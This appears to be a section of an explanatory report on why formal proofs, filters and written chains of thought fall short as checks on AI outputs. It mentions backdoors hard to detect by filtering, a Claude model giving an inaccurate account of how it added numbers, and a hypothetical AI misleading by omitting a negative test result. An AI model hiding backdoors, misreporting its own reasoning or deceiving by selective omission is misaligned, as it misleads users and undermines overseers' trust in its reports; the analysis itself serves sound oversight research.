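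Without a proof, people would have to rely on testing, inspecting or filtering the successor, and a capable adversary can defeat these methods. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a developer could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, any filter much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts.

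### Written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, can look like a proof, but it is in ordinary language and has no fixed rules that a program can check it against. A step may rely on a fact that the model left out, or use the same word in two senses.

A model's written reasoning leaves out almost everything the model computed. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion weights to produce each token, but it chooses the token from a list of about 200,000, so each token conveys at most 18 bits. The written reasoning can also describe a different method from the one the model used. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When they asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

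A proof of inference would show that a particular model wrote the text, but the reasoning in the text could still be wrong or have little to do with the answer. The execution trace behind that proof records the whole computation, but it consists of billions of numbers and does not show that the answer is right either.

Even in mathematics, the argument people read may differ from the one a program checked. In September 2026, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Readers can therefore trust the theorem because of the Lean proof, but the Lean proof does not confirm the paper's argument.

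To formalise an ordinary argument, someone has to separate its premises from the steps that follow from them. Suppose an AI argues that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne truck because its four beams share the load equally and each can hold 15 tonnes. Lean can check that a quarter of 40 is 10, which is less than 15, but not whether the beams share the load equally or whether rust has weakened them. The proof establishes only that no beam will be overloaded if the premises are true, so it can be valid even when the bridge is unsafe.

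Formalisation works best when most of an argument's content is in its steps, as in mathematics, tax calculations and claims about fully described programs. In statistics, Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the data and the assumption that the sample was random, but someone has to find out separately whether it was. Legal and medical arguments often depend on analogy, experience or a judgement about which reasons matter most. People can write such a judgement as a premise, but Lean will then accept it without evidence.

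A formal argument can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose 70% of patients with a fever and a cough have flu, and one patient with both symptoms has just tested negative for it. The 70% figure is still true of patients with those symptoms, but it is no longer a good guide to this patient. An AI that knew about the test could leave it out and give a valid proof of the 70% figure from true premises, which Lean would accept. In a debate, an opponent who knew about the test could mention it, and the judge would then have to decide how much it mattered.
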